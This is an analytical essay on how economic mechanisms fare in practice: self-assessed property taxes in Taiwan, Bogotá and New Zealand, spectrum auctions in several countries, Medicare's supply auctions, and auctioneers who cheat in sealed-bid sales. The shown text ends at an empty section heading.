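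Two reassessments of one region can't show whether the cooperation or the state of the market made the difference. By another measure, homeowners there were worse off than before, since homes made up 68% of the tax base after the appeals, the highest share since the office began tracking it in 2019. Personal appearances are also hard to scale because the office can attend only a small fraction of the hearings, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Assessor's Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings*, and Kaegi has called for regulation of the appraisals that owners submit.

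Kaegi won't pursue it himself. Patrick Hynes, who left the assessor's office in 2020 out of frustration with his leadership, defeated him in the Democratic primary in March 2026 and promised stability and better relations with the board (Quig, 2026, *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows 'stability,' detente with appeals board*). In October, Kaegi defended his record at his last budget hearing and urged his successor to take up several unfinished reforms, according to Quig's report on that hearing (2026). Hynes won the general election on 3 November.

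Hynes calls the system broken and mismanaged. In WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026), he said his immediate tasks were to finish the outgoing assessor's last reassessment, clear a backlog of corrections for past errors, and then reassess Chicago in time for tax bills to go out on schedule. He also disputed that falling office values downtown shift the tax onto homeowners dollar for dollar, arguing that two thirds of the central business district lies in special development districts that absorb much of the change.

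An office that produced fair values could still fail at administration by sending bills late or leaving errors uncorrected. Better relations between the assessor and the board could mean that the two offices keep sharing data, which seems to have helped in 2025, or only that the assessor contests fewer of the board's reductions. Chicago's sales ratios after the next reassessment should show which happened, provided nobody has adjusted the assessments of the homes that sold.

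## Self-assessed property tax and the incentive to declare honestly

Owners know about damp walls and new kitchens that an assessor has to guess at. The solution from mechanism design is to ask the owner what the property is worth and make a false answer expensive. Under a self-assessed property tax, owners declare a value, pay tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that amount. An owner who declares too little saves tax but may lose the house for less than it is worth to her. If she declares too much, she is less likely to be forced to sell but pays more tax. No official has to estimate a value, so owners have no official valuation to appeal.

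Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, proposed a self-assessed land tax in the early twentieth century. As Brown (1967) explains in *A Successful Use of Taxation to Promote Land Reform*, landowners would report a value, and the state would tax them on it and could buy the land at that price. Any later rise in value caused by the city's growth would belong to the public. In *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America* (1965), the economist Arnold Harberger advised governments to publish the declared values and make owners sell to any bidder who offered, say, 20% more. He called this "simple and essentially foolproof".

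According to Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, Harberger designed the tax for countries whose governments had little administrative capacity, but they are interested in how it affects who ends up with the property. An owner who can refuse to sell will hold out for more than the property is worth to her, so some sales that would benefit both sides never happen. Myerson's mediator, who lost one trade in twelve, had the same problem, and Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure avoids it when the traders' values are private and the owner may refuse. Holding out costs the owner money if she must name her price in advance and pay tax on it.

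### The tax rate that makes honesty pay

Suppose an owner values her property at *v*, declares *p* and pays tax at rate *t* on *p*. A buyer willing to pay *p* turns up with probability 1 − *F*(*p*), where *F*(*p*) is the chance that the best buyer values the property at less than *p*. She ends the year with *p* if the property sells and *v* if it doesn't, so her expected position after tax is

*v* + (1 − *F*(*p*))(*p* − *v*) − *tp*.

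If she raises *p* by a dollar, she gains a dollar whenever a buyer still comes, and she pays *t* more in tax for certain. She also puts off a few buyers, which costs her *f*(*p*)(*p* − *v*), where *f* is the density of buyers' values. At her best declaration these effects cancel out:

1 − *F*(*p*) − *f*(*p*)(*p* − *v*) = *t*.

If she declares honestly, *p* equals *v* and the term for lost buyers disappears. Honesty can therefore be best only if *t* = 1 − *F*(*v*), so that the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at her true value. Posner and Weyl call this chance the turnover rate. In their illustration both rates are 30%, so each extra dollar on the price brings in 30 cents on average and costs 30 cents in tax. She gains by declaring more than *v* if the tax is lower than the turnover rate, and by declaring less if it is higher.

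The correct tax rate depends on *v*, the number the tax is supposed to reveal, so setting the rate requires an estimate of *v* that a second-price auction doesn't need. Two people who own identical houses but value them differently would need different rates. Posner and Weyl concede in a footnote that no rate is exactly right when the owner's value is unknown.

The incentive also depends on enforcement. Let *q* be the chance that a forced sale is carried out once a buyer requests it. The condition for honesty becomes *t* = *q*(1 − *F*(*v*)), so the operator also has to know *q*.

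An example of the author's own shows how much it matters. Buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the owner's value is 60, so a willing buyer appears at the honest price 40% of the time. Her best declaration is

*p* = (100 + *v* − 100*t*/*q*) / 2,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Tax rate *t* | Chance *q* that a forced sale goes through | Best declaration when *v* = 60 |
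|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 60 |
| 40% | 50% | 40 |
| 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 10% | 100% | 75 |

With a 40% tax, the owner declares his true value if every forced sale goes through, but declares a value of zero if only one in four does. If half go through, the operator could get an honest declaration by cutting the tax to 20%, but only if he knew that half went through. Even when every forced sale goes through, a 40% tax leads only an owner with this valuation to declare honestly. The owner of an identical house who values it at 20 would declare 40, and one who values it at 90 would declare 75. With Harberger's 20% margin added, the first owner would declare about 53, knowing that a buyer would have to pay about 63.

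Actual property taxes are far lower than 40%, and buyers are scarcer than in the example. If the tax is 1.5% and a willing buyer appears at the honest price one year in twenty, owners would declare honestly if 30% of attempted forced sales went through, and would declare too much if more did. So when owners facing a low tax rate declare far too little, they probably think a forced sale is very unlikely.

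### Taiwan's declarations at 80%

Sun's party governed Taiwan after 1949 and began to apply his scheme to urban land in 1956. Officials first surveyed prices and published a value for each area, and owners then declared their own values. The basic tax rate was 1.5%, with higher rates for large holdings. Brown reports that the land law kept declarations within 20% of the official value, so owners could correct only small errors by the assessor. Under the urban statute as amended in 1964, the government could respond to a lower declaration by buying the land or by taxing the owner on the official value, which needed no money.

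In Taipei's 1978 round, 97.19% of owners took the discount the law allowed by declaring exactly 80% of the official value, according to material put before Taiwan's legislature in 1985. The legislature then amended the law so that anyone who filed nothing counted as having declared 80%. In earlier rounds more than 99% of owners had filed a declaration, but in 1987 only 1.24% did. By then self-assessment had become an automatic 20% discount on the official assessment.

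Sun had relied on owners' fear of being bought out to keep declared values up, but the state lacked the money to buy much land. Under the 1968 version of the statute, *實施都市平均地權條例*, it therefore paid the first 33,000 Taiwan dollars in cash and a growing share of the rest in land bonds, with everything above 200,000 in bonds. An owner bought out for a million would have received about 62,000 in cash.

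Some owners instead had an incentive to declare too high a value. An owner whose plot was zoned for a road could expect the state to buy it, and might owe little or no tax in the meantime. The 1964 version of *實施都市平均地權條例* forbade such owners to declare more than the official value. Both changes replaced the owner's judgement with the assessor's where the incentive to be honest was weak.

Good counts of how often the government bought land from owners who under-declared its value are hard to find. The best figures are for owners who left building land empty, and come from a 2026 investigation by the Control Yuan (監察院), the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials. In 1980 Taipei gave the owners of 4,214 vacant plots a year to build. Shortly before the deadline, 81% of the area was still empty, and the cabinet ordered the city to buy every plot not built on in time. By June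 1983 the city had bought 117 plots, while 1,347 plots, making up 19% of the area, were still empty.

The government attributed this fall to the threat of purchase, and it may be right, although land prices were also rising and some owners had obtained extensions. If the threat did cause the fall, the state didn't need to buy often, as long as owners believed that it would. Taiwan's land offices don't seem to have convinced owners that the state would buy land declared at a low value.

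It is harder to say whether the scheme raised revenue or made declarations more accurate. Brown judged it a success and quoted the provincial Land Bureau, which reported that large owners had sold 28% of their urban land and that much more land had gone into construction since 1963. But the Bureau had an interest in the result, the economy was growing, and the figures don't compare declared values with prices. Brown also wrote that speculators weren't holding vacant lots on the island, but twelve years later Taipei alone counted 8,142 vacant building plots.

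The legal scholar Yun-chien Chang, who wrote a 2012 article on self-assessed compensation for land takings, says his studies of past practice in Taiwan show systematic under-compensation. Low official values would produce that result, and so would low declarations wherever compensation followed the declared value. The two causes are hard to separate because 97% of declarations were tied to the official value.

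### Bogotá and New Zealand

Colombia's *Ley 44 de 1990* lets a city that requires annual declarations tax the owner's own valuation instead of the value in the official land register (the cadastre). Bogotá introduced self-assessment under its 1993 charter. *Ley 601 de 2000* made the owner's figure the tax base there from 2000, with the cadastral value as the minimum. An owner who faces no real prospect of a forced sale has no reason to declare more than the minimum, so the accuracy of the tax again depended on official valuation.

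The city then improved the official values. Between 2000 and 2003, under Mayor Antanas Mockus, it updated the records of more than 1.7 million properties, about 100,000 of them new to the register. According to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *The Bogotá Cadastre*, this raised the total cadastral value by about a third. A rough calculation put the extra tax at 24 million US dollars a year, while the work cost around 4 million. The calculation may be optimistic, but it would have to be badly wrong for the work not to have paid for itself.

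Self-assessment may also have helped revenue, and other Colombian cities took an interest in it. Its effect is hard to isolate because Bogotá changed much else about its government in the same decade. The cadastre asked owners to estimate their property's value and added their answers to the usual data in its statistical model. Owners' estimates can improve an official valuation, though an owner who expects a higher estimate to raise her tax still has a reason to understate the value. Tax rates in Bogotá now depend on a property's use and cadastral value, according to the OECD's *Towards a more progressive property tax in Bogotá*.

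New Zealand's land tax of 1891 is sometimes cited as an early example, but the record is thin and the scheme differed from self-assessment. The Land and Income-tax Department's report of July 1892 describes a general valuation of land, so officials rather than owners supplied the starting figures. An owner who disputed the official value could end up selling to the state. The government bought the Cheviot Hills estate in Canterbury in 1893 after its trustees did so. This purchase shows that a government can carry out the threat to buy, even against a very large landowner, but not whether the threat made other owners more honest.

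The central feature of Harberger's proposal is that any member of the public can force a sale at the declared price, and none of these governments allowed that. Epstein (2014) observes in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* that, despite scholars' enthusiasm for such schemes, no one had moved to adopt them in any active real estate market, even as an experiment. A defender of the tax can fairly say that Taiwan and Bogotá tested something weaker. Still, both began with owners' declarations and kept strengthening the official values around them, which is evidence of how governments apply the idea.

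Posner and Weyl point out that related mechanisms are common in horse racing, where an owner may enter a horse at a price others can pay to buy it. Racing has advantages over housing, because many of the people at the track know horses and a sale does not force anyone out of their home.

### Objections and the replies of Posner and Weyl

Suppose a house would fetch $300,000 on the market, but its owner is so attached to it that she wouldn't leave for less than $600,000. An accurate assessor would tax her on $300,000. Under the self-assessed tax, she must either pay tax on about twice that or risk having to move. Posner and Weyl reply that she can keep the house by declaring a high value, and that current law already contains, in hidden form, the features of the tax that people may object to. For instance, governments force some sales when a developer needs many adjoining plots. But these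 sales are exceptions, while the new tax would expose every home to a forced sale all the time. Declaring a high value is also easier for a rich owner than for a poor one who is equally attached to her home.

They have a better reply, which is to start with assets such as broadcast spectrum, to which few people are emotionally attached. They consider spectrum, internet domain names and leases of natural resources the straightforward cases, and land and houses more complicated. *Ownership of the Means of Production* (Weyl and Zhang, 2016) likewise proposes the tax for licences to use publicly owned resources.

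The tax also discourages improvements. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000, both for herself and for any buyer. If she then declares the higher value, a 30% tax adds $30,000 to her bill and leaves her with $70,000 of the gain. That is less than the improvement costs, so she doesn't make it.

Their remedy is to set the tax below the turnover rate, especially where outsiders can't easily observe investment. At 10%, the owner would keep $90,000 and make the improvement. But a tax below the turnover rate leads owners to declare too much, like the owner in the last row of the table, who values her property at 60 and declares 75. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, a short post introducing the idea, Posner says the tax would produce valuations as honest as the need to protect investment allows. The version they recommend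 therefore makes declarations somewhat dishonest by design. That may be a sensible tradeoff for someone who wants property to change hands more easily, but a tax office that wants accurate values would have to correct for the excess, which again requires knowing about buyers and enforcement.

Predatory buyers can also exploit forced sales. A rival might buy a workshop to close it, or a speculator might search the register for owners who had guessed too low. The buyer must pay the value the owner declared, so an owner who declared her true value loses nothing. But this only protects owners who know what their property is worth to them and keep their declarations up to date, which excludes someone who forgets to revise hers in a rising market.

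If a property has only one plausible buyer, the owner and buyer may collude. The owner declares a low value, and the buyer promises to pay more than that if he ever buys, in return for a share of the tax saved. Posner and Weyl answer that such deals are fragile, since the buyer is always tempted to take the property at the low price. They add that the tax would still help property reach better users even if it lost revenue. The first point seems right for strangers, but less so for companies that deal with each other every year. The second is little help to a government that adopted the tax to raise revenue.

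The state can also abuse its power to buy land. In 1983 Taipei compulsorily bought a vacant plot registered to the daughter of Fu Chao-shu, a newspaper publisher who had clashed with Taiwan's authoritarian government and left the country. She had argued that a lawsuit over a mortgage prevented her from building, and the city had extended her deadline to February 1983, about three months after the final judgment in the suit. The city paid 14.55 million Taiwan dollars, more than half of which went to taxes, and resold the plot in 1987 for 27.66 million. The difference doesn't prove that the original price was unfair, because four years had passed and two earlier attempts to sell had failed. When the Control Yuan investigated a complaint from the family, its investigators were more troubled that the city had bought so few of the plots whose owners missed the deadline. They found grounds to strongly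 suspect political persecution and asked the cabinet to examine it.

To remove this kind of discretion, Posner and Weyl suggest that an algorithm or a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single office controls, could run the register and apply the rules without officials. This would prevent an office from choosing its targets, at least if any private buyer could act. A ledger can record a new owner, but the police or a court must still remove an occupant who won't leave, and a government can suspend the law behind the ledger. The central government halted Taipei's purchases of vacant land after the first of five planned phases.

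## Auctions with sound rules and faulty running

No government has run Harberger's tax as he designed it, but governments on six continents have auctioned radio licences. They often published the bids, so outsiders can see which assumption behind an auction failed and roughly what the failure cost.

Governments used to give radio spectrum away. In the United States, regulators held hearings at which lawyers and lobbyists argued that their clients deserved free licences, and a case could take years. Applications for cellular licences then overwhelmed the hearings, so in 1982 Congress agreed to lotteries. Speculators entered the lotteries and resold their licences to telephone companies. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, partly blames the lotteries for the late arrival of nationwide mobile service. According to Radio Spectrum Management's *Radiocommunications History in New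 Zealand*, New Zealand gave licences to whoever applied first, and officials thought this method would break down once they opened telecommunications to competition.

Congress authorised auctions in 1993. Vice President Al Gore described the aim as "putting licenses into the hands of those who value them the most". In theory, an auction could do this without any official knowing what a licence was worth, and it would also raise money. The chairman of the telephone company MCI scoffed at the idea that the government would get 10 billion dollars for the licences. It got 17 billion, according to McAfee in *Auction Design for the Real World*. McAfee and Milgrom helped to design the American rules.

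### New Zealand's second-price sale of 1990

New Zealand had started earlier. On the advice of the consulting firm NERA, it sold each licence in a separate sealed-bid, second-price auction. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in such an auction even when few people take part, but the seller's revenue depends on the second-highest bid. The government set no reserve price, the minimum a winner must pay. The results for seven nationwide television licences, which Milgrom reproduces, were as follows.

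| Winner | Lot | Bid (thousand NZ$) | Paid (thousand NZ$) | Paid as a share of bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 1 | 2,371 | 401 | 17% |
| Sky Network TV | 2 | 2,273 | 401 | 18% |
| Sky Network TV | 3 | 2,273 | 401 | 18% |
| Sky Network TV | 5 | 1,121 | 401 | 36% |
| United Christian Broadcast | 7 | 685 | 401 | 59% |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 6 | 401 | 100 | 25% |
| BCL | 4 | 255 | 200 | 78% |

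The winners bid 9.4 million dollars in total and paid 2.3 million. Other lots sold for a far smaller share of the winning bid. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan 1994) reports that one firm bid 100,000 dollars and paid 6 dollars, and another bid 7 million dollars and paid 5,000. The second firm was probably Telecom, the former state monopoly, since Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2* lists a nationwide cellular band that went to a Telecom company for exactly 5,000 dollars.

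Consultants had projected revenue of 250 million dollars, and Milgrom puts the actual total at 36 million. The cellular tender alone brought in 36.4 million, so his figure seems to leave out the television licences. Including them barely changes the shortfall.

The auction design assumed competition that did not materialize. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With one bidder, a second-price auction raises nothing without a reserve price, but an average of 25 with a reserve of 50. The same reserve increases the average from 33 to 42 with two bidders, and from 50 to 53 with three. A reserve price therefore matters most when few people bid. If the firm that bid 7 million was willing to pay that much, a reserve of 1 million would have raised 200 times what it paid.

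After court action, the government tendered almost the same cellular band again in 1993, and Telecom Australia paid 13 million dollars for it, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results*. Mobile licences had probably gained value by then, so the difference overstates the loss in 1990.

Whoever sets the reserve price has to estimate what the item is worth, which is the same problem the assessor faces. Officials may also prefer a low reserve because they fear the embarrassment of an unsold licence, as Klemperer (2002) notes in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*.

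A reserve price wouldn't have fixed the design error in the television sale. The proof that honest bidding is best applies to the sale of a single item, but this sale offered seven nearly identical licences. A broadcaster that wanted one licence had to guess which to bid for, and if it bid on several it might win them all. The Totalisator Agency Board bid 401,000 dollars on six lots and won one. The same bid would also have won lot 4, the only lot it skipped.

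After the public outcry, the government switched to auctions in which winners pay their own bids. Milgrom notes that this didn't guarantee higher prices but did hide the bidders' profits from the public. The guessing problem remained until 1996, when New Zealand began selling licences in simultaneous ascending auctions, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. Bidding in these auctions stays open on every licence until nobody wants to raise any price, so bidders can switch to cheaper licences as prices rise.

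### Australia's bids without deposits

Australia's 1993 sale of satellite television licences used sealed bids, and the winner was to pay what it had bid. The government required no deposit and set no penalty for default. Two bidders each submitted many different bids for the same licences, then defaulted on the ones they no longer wanted. According to McAfee's figures, the price of one licence fell from 212 million Australian dollars to 117 million after the defaults, and the price of another fell from 177 million to 77 million.

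Suppose a company bids 212, 180, 150 and 120 million for one licence and the best rival bid is 115 million. Once the envelopes are open, the company can withdraw its three highest bids and pay 120 million. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction normally has to guess how high its rivals will go, but free withdrawal let these bidders find out before settling on a price.

The 95 million dollar fall in the price of the first licence is a poor measure of lost revenue, because the bidder may never have meant to pay 212 million. The government did lose time as the defaults dragged on, and it risked selling to whoever was most willing to make promises. Klemperer observes that if a company can escape its bid through bankruptcy, the auction favours weakly financed bidders over those who would have to pay.

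The American rules of 1994 closed this gap. Bidders had to pay deposits, and anyone who withdrew a bid owed the difference if the licence later sold for less. Under that rule, withdrawing the bid of 212 million and buying at 117 million would have cost the company 95 million in penalties, leaving it no better off. But the government still had to collect what bidders owed, and Klemperer reports that American spectrum auctions later had many defaults, often after long delays, and that India had the same problem.

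### Signals between bidders in Germany

In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction. Each new bid on a block had to exceed the previous one by at least 10%. Only two bidders were serious, and the result depended on their competing with each other.

Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 million gives almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil inferred that if it bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and didn't bid on the others, Mannesmann would not outbid it. T-Mobil did this, and the auction closed after two rounds with each company holding half the blocks at the same low price. A T-Mobil manager said afterwards that there had been no agreement, but that the company had understood Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

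Bidders can also threaten each other this way. In an American auction in 1996 and 1997, U.S. West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had seemed sure to win. McLeod gave up Rochester and then outbid U.S. West in Iowa, so the threat cost U.S. West nothing.

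The German case is gaming, not an administrative failure, because the officials followed their rules and neither company broke them. The minimum increment was meant to keep the auction moving, but it gave the companies a way to communicate. Klemperer lists several fixes, such as requiring round numbers, hiding who made each bid, and selling fewer, larger lots that are harder to share out. Bidders could still signal in Germany's next auction, in 2000. One admitted privately to the *Financial Times* that it had changed the last digit of a bid to show that it would settle for less.

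### Britain's rules in four countries

Six European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones in 2000, and Denmark followed in 2001. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares these sales, which all offered similar spectrum.

| Sale | On offer | Bidders | Euros per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, spring 2000 | 5 licences | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 170 |
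| Germany, summer 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy, October 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 240 |
| Austria, November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland, late 2000 | 4 licences | 4 | 20 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | 4 licences | 5 | 95 |

The Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland each ran an ascending auction closely modelled on Britain's. Britain had four established mobile operators and five licences, none of which could be divided or combined, so at least one had to go to a newcomer. Because Britain went first, nobody knew which newcomer it would be. The government had also spent years planning the sale and persuading companies to enter, and nine newcomers bid against the established operators.

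The Netherlands had five established operators for its five licences. In an ascending auction a strong company can always top a weaker one's bid, so outsiders had little reason to enter. The strongest outsiders formed partnerships with the Dutch operators instead, and only one weak newcomer, Versatel, entered. Telfort, an established operator, wrote to Versatel during the auction and threatened to sue for damages if it kept bidding. Versatel complained to the government, but the government did nothing and Versatel quit. The sale raised less than 3 billion euros, while the government had expected almost 10 billion.

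The government had good reason not to punish Telfort. Expelling it would have left five bidders for five licences and ended the auction immediately, and a fine would have needed to reach hundreds of millions of euros to matter. The threat of a penalty was therefore least credible when the other bidders had the most to gain from one company's departure.

Switzerland had nine potential bidders a week before its auction. The government then allowed last-minute joint bids, which left only four bidders for four licences. It had set the reserve price per inhabitant at a thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had earned. It postponed the sale for a month and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders argued successfully that it was legally bound by the original ones. They paid little more than the reserve. Unlike the operators in earlier sections, who did harm by departing from their rules,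 the Swiss government lost revenue because it had to follow them. Britain had reserved the right to cancel its auction in such circumstances.

Falling markets explain part of the difference. European telecom shares lost more than a third of their value between the British and Swiss sales, and analysts cut their forecasts for Switzerland from as much as 1,000 euros per inhabitant to between 400 and 600. But five days before the auction, the Swiss regulator still predicted about 400. Klemperer cites a study which found that the share price of Swisscom, one of the winners, rose sharply when the number of bidders fell to four and again when the government gave up trying to change the rules. These rises imply that investors had expected the licences to cost several hundred euros more per inhabitant. He concludes that all the sales in 2000 should have raised at least 300 euros per inhabitant. On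 that estimate, the fall in the market could account for a drop from 650 to 300, and the small number of bidders and low reserve price could account for the remaining drop to 20.

Klemperer calls these failures of design, because a competent designer would have counted the established operators. That is fair criticism of the people who copied the British rules. But for estimating an administrative gap, it matters more that auctions with nearly the same rules raised between 20 and 650 euros per inhabitant, depending on which bidders took part and what the government did to attract them.

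Denmark had four established operators and four licences, the same unpromising balance as the Netherlands. The auction's designers had read Klemperer's warnings and chose sealed bids, which give a weaker company some chance of winning because stronger ones must guess how much they need to bid. They also kept the number of bidders secret, so the established operators couldn't safely bid low. A newcomer entered and beat one of them. Revenue was 95 euros per inhabitant, almost double most forecasts, even though the market had collapsed.

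### Klemperer's thesis and its limits

Klemperer concludes from these cases that "good auction design is mostly good elementary economics". The designer should attract bidders and stop them colluding, as a regulator would in any industry. Most auction theory assumes a fixed number of bidders who don't cooperate, and studies finer questions, such as how bidders respond to risk. In the numerical example above, a third bidder raises average revenue from 33 to 50, while the best reserve price raises it only to 42.

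In his lecture on the abuse of theory, Klemperer also says that economic theorists like himself "deserve some of the blame" for the European and Asian failures. Many economists learn a theorem in graduate school that favours ascending auctions, but it assumes a fixed number of bidders, and choosing an ascending auction can itself reduce that number.

In 1995 Glaxo offered 9 billion pounds for the drug company Wellcome. One rival was willing to pay about 10 billion, and another considered offering 11 billion. But Wellcome was worth slightly more to Glaxo than to either rival, and Glaxo let it be known that it would almost certainly top any other offer. Bidding would have cost the rivals tens of millions, so neither bid, and Glaxo bought Wellcome for 9 billion.

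Klemperer's thesis needs some qualification, because he is comparing an auction he helped to design with other people's. His preferred remedy, the Anglo-Dutch auction, begins with open bidding and ends with sealed offers from the last few bidders. It did extremely well in laboratory tests for the British sale, but Britain dropped it when a fifth licence became available. Denmark's success supports sealed bids, but it is evidence from one small country. Klemperer also accepts that his concerns matter less where many bidders can enter easily, as in sales of government bonds.

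Revenue is also a narrow measure of an auction's success. Klemperer found no clear evidence that some countries had allocated their licences more efficiently than others, so observers compared revenue. Myers, who spent 25 years at Britain's communications regulator, ranks efficiency above revenue in *Spectrum Auctions* (2023) and recommends reserve prices below market value so that no spectrum goes unsold. But that advice doesn't justify Switzerland's reserve price, which was a twentieth of what the government expected.

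### Medicare's median price

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, buys wheelchairs, oxygen equipment and similar supplies. It used to pay prices from an official schedule, which were often far above market prices. In 2011 it began paying prices set by auction in nine areas. Medicare ranked suppliers from the lowest bid upwards and accepted enough of them to meet expected demand. It then paid every winner the median of the winning bids, and winners could decline the contract if they didn't like that price.

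Suppose five suppliers have costs of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and Medicare needs three of them. If they bid their costs, the three lowest bidders win and Medicare pays the median of their bids, 70. The supplier with a cost of 80 would lose money at that price and declines, so Medicare is one supplier short. If Medicare had paid the lowest losing bid, 90, all three would have accepted.

Suppliers may not bid honestly either. The supplier with a cost of 100 can bid 10 to make sure it wins, then decline if the price is too low. If the others do the same, the median falls so low that nobody delivers.

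Merlob, Plott and Zhang tested Medicare's auction rules in the laboratory in *The CMS Auction* (2012). The auction failed to produce competitive prices or meet demand. Paying winners the lowest losing bid did better on every measure of efficiency they used. By then, more than a hundred economists had written to Congress to criticise Medicare's rules.

The programme did better than the laboratory version. Most suppliers who were offered contracts accepted them, and the agency reported saving about 200 million dollars in the first year and finding no harm to patients' health. The need to keep customers may have restrained real suppliers more than the rules did. The savings don't vindicate the auction, because the old prices were so high that almost any competition would have lowered them.

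Medicare's use of the median price was a design error, unlike the failures in the other cases. No theorem supported it, and officials ran the auction much as they had written it. Medicare's failure to enforce bids was closer to Australia's missing deposits. A 2015 law addressed it by requiring bidders to post a bond, which they could lose by refusing a contract. For the round that was to take effect in 2021, Medicare also replaced the median with the highest winning bid. Even with these better rules, it awarded contracts in only two of fifteen product categories, because the bids in the other thirteen wouldn't have produced the savings it expected.

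### Beauty contests and the American record

Even a bad auction may be better than awarding licences without one. Several European governments awarded their 3G licences in "beauty contests", in which officials compare applicants' plans, much as American regulators had done in their hearings. Klemperer calls the results generally dismal. In France, two companies agreed to pay the equivalent of 330 euros per inhabitant, while others probably valued the licences as highly but held out for a lower price. A winner in Norway later handed its licence back for nothing, though this reflects the collapse of the market as much as the method. Governments may also use these contests to secure better coverage, which revenue figures don't measure. Still, even Switzerland's auction raised 20 euros per inhabitant, whereas the American hearings gave licences away.

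The United States held a more mature auction in 2016 and 2017, the incentive auction, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sought to buy airwaves from television stations and sell them to mobile companies. It offered each station a high price and lowered it in steps, so an owner with one station only needed to stay in until the price fell below what the station's airwaves were worth to her. At each step, computers checked whether the stations that had left could still fit into the remaining channels.

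The sale could close only if the buyers' money covered the cost. At the first target, 126 megahertz, stations wanted about $86 billion and mobile companies offered about $23 billion. The FCC reduced the target three times, and the sale closed at 84 megahertz, with buyers paying about $19.8 billion and stations receiving about $10 billion. A looser rule might have committed the government to a purchase it couldn't afford.

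The auction was still difficult to administer. Hundreds of stations had to change channels, and the fund for their moving costs proved too small, so Congress added up to a billion dollars in 2018. The simple strategy also applied only to owners of a single station. Doraszelski, Seim, Sinkinson and colleagues showed in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (2017) that an owner of several stations could gain by holding one back to raise the price of the others.

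*A Tale of Two Auctions* (Edward Nik-Khah, 2008) disputes economists' frequent portrayal of the American auctions as a triumph of theory. Nik-Khah argues that telephone companies hired many of the game theorists involved, that the theorists' proposals served their clients' interests, and that the final rules owed more to the contest between those interests than to any theorem. Milgrom agrees that companies brought in academics, who produced many proposals. But he stresses that the FCC official in charge, Evan Kwerel, had unusual freedom to choose among them, and that the commission hired McMillan as its own expert.

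Klemperer gives an example that fits Nik-Khah's argument. Before bidding for the Los Angeles licence, Pacific Telephone paid a leading auction theorist to give the rest of the industry seminars on the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The lesson was that anyone who outbid Pacific Telephone, the local company, would probably regret it. The Los Angeles licence sold for 26 dollars per inhabitant, while the Chicago licence, which the industry considered less valuable, sold for 31.

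The auctions still succeeded, but Nik-Khah's argument makes them weaker evidence that a proof predicts performance. If they owed much of their success to lobbying, laboratory tests and practical judgement, that success gives less reason to trust an untried mechanism supported only by a proof.

Defenders of auctions can reply that auctions improved because their failures were public. Anyone could see that a firm had bid 7 million dollars and paid 5,000, but a hearing that picks the wrong company leaves no losing bid to compare with the price. The United States penalized withdrawn bids and Denmark used sealed envelopes to address problems that earlier sales had exposed.

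After Britain's auction, companies knew which of them were strongest and how expensive real competition could be, and they became better at forming partnerships before the next sale. Klemperer thinks that governments meanwhile became less careful, copying Britain's rules in a hurry and leaving out its safeguards. Even when the remedy is known, the people running an auction may not adopt it. At about the time of the Danish sale, Hong Kong planned a similar auction for four licences, but its established operators successfully lobbied for a simple ascending auction instead, and exactly four bidders entered.

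## Operators who depart from the rules and participants who misread them

The officials in most of these sales followed the rules they had adopted, good or bad. But a seller can also announce good rules and secretly break them. This is easy in a sealed second-price auction, because the winner pays the second-highest bid, which she never sees.

### What an invented bid is worth

Suppose two bidders in a sealed-bid auction have values that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both bid their true values, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The lower bid averages 33 and the higher one 67. An auctioneer who opens the envelopes and invents a bid just below the highest doubles her average revenue, and the winner can't tell.

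Bidders who suspect this will bid less. Let *c* be the chance, in their view, that the winner will end up paying her own bid. If a bidder's rival bids *k* times his value and she bids *kx*, she wins with probability *x*/100, and her expected gain is

(*vx* − *ckx*² − (1 − *c*)*kx*²/2) / 100.

Bidding the same fraction *k* of her own value is best only if *k* = 1/(1 + *c*). The table shows the effect on revenue.

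| Suspected chance of cheating | Bid as a share of value | Revenue if the auctioneer is honest | Revenue if she always invents a bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33 | 67 |
| 25% | 80% | 27 | 53 |
| 100% | 50% | 17 | 33 |

An honest auctioneer loses a fifth of her revenue if bidders think there is a one-in-four chance that she cheats. Cheating doubles her revenue from a single sale, whatever the bidders think.

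The table leaves out reputation, which matters to anyone who holds a sale every month, but reputation protects bidders only if somebody discovers the cheating. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a man who ran second-price auctions in Connecticut and took bids by post. He once charged an elderly, trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was far lower. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him and could see the other bids, objected.

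### Credible mechanisms and the trilemma

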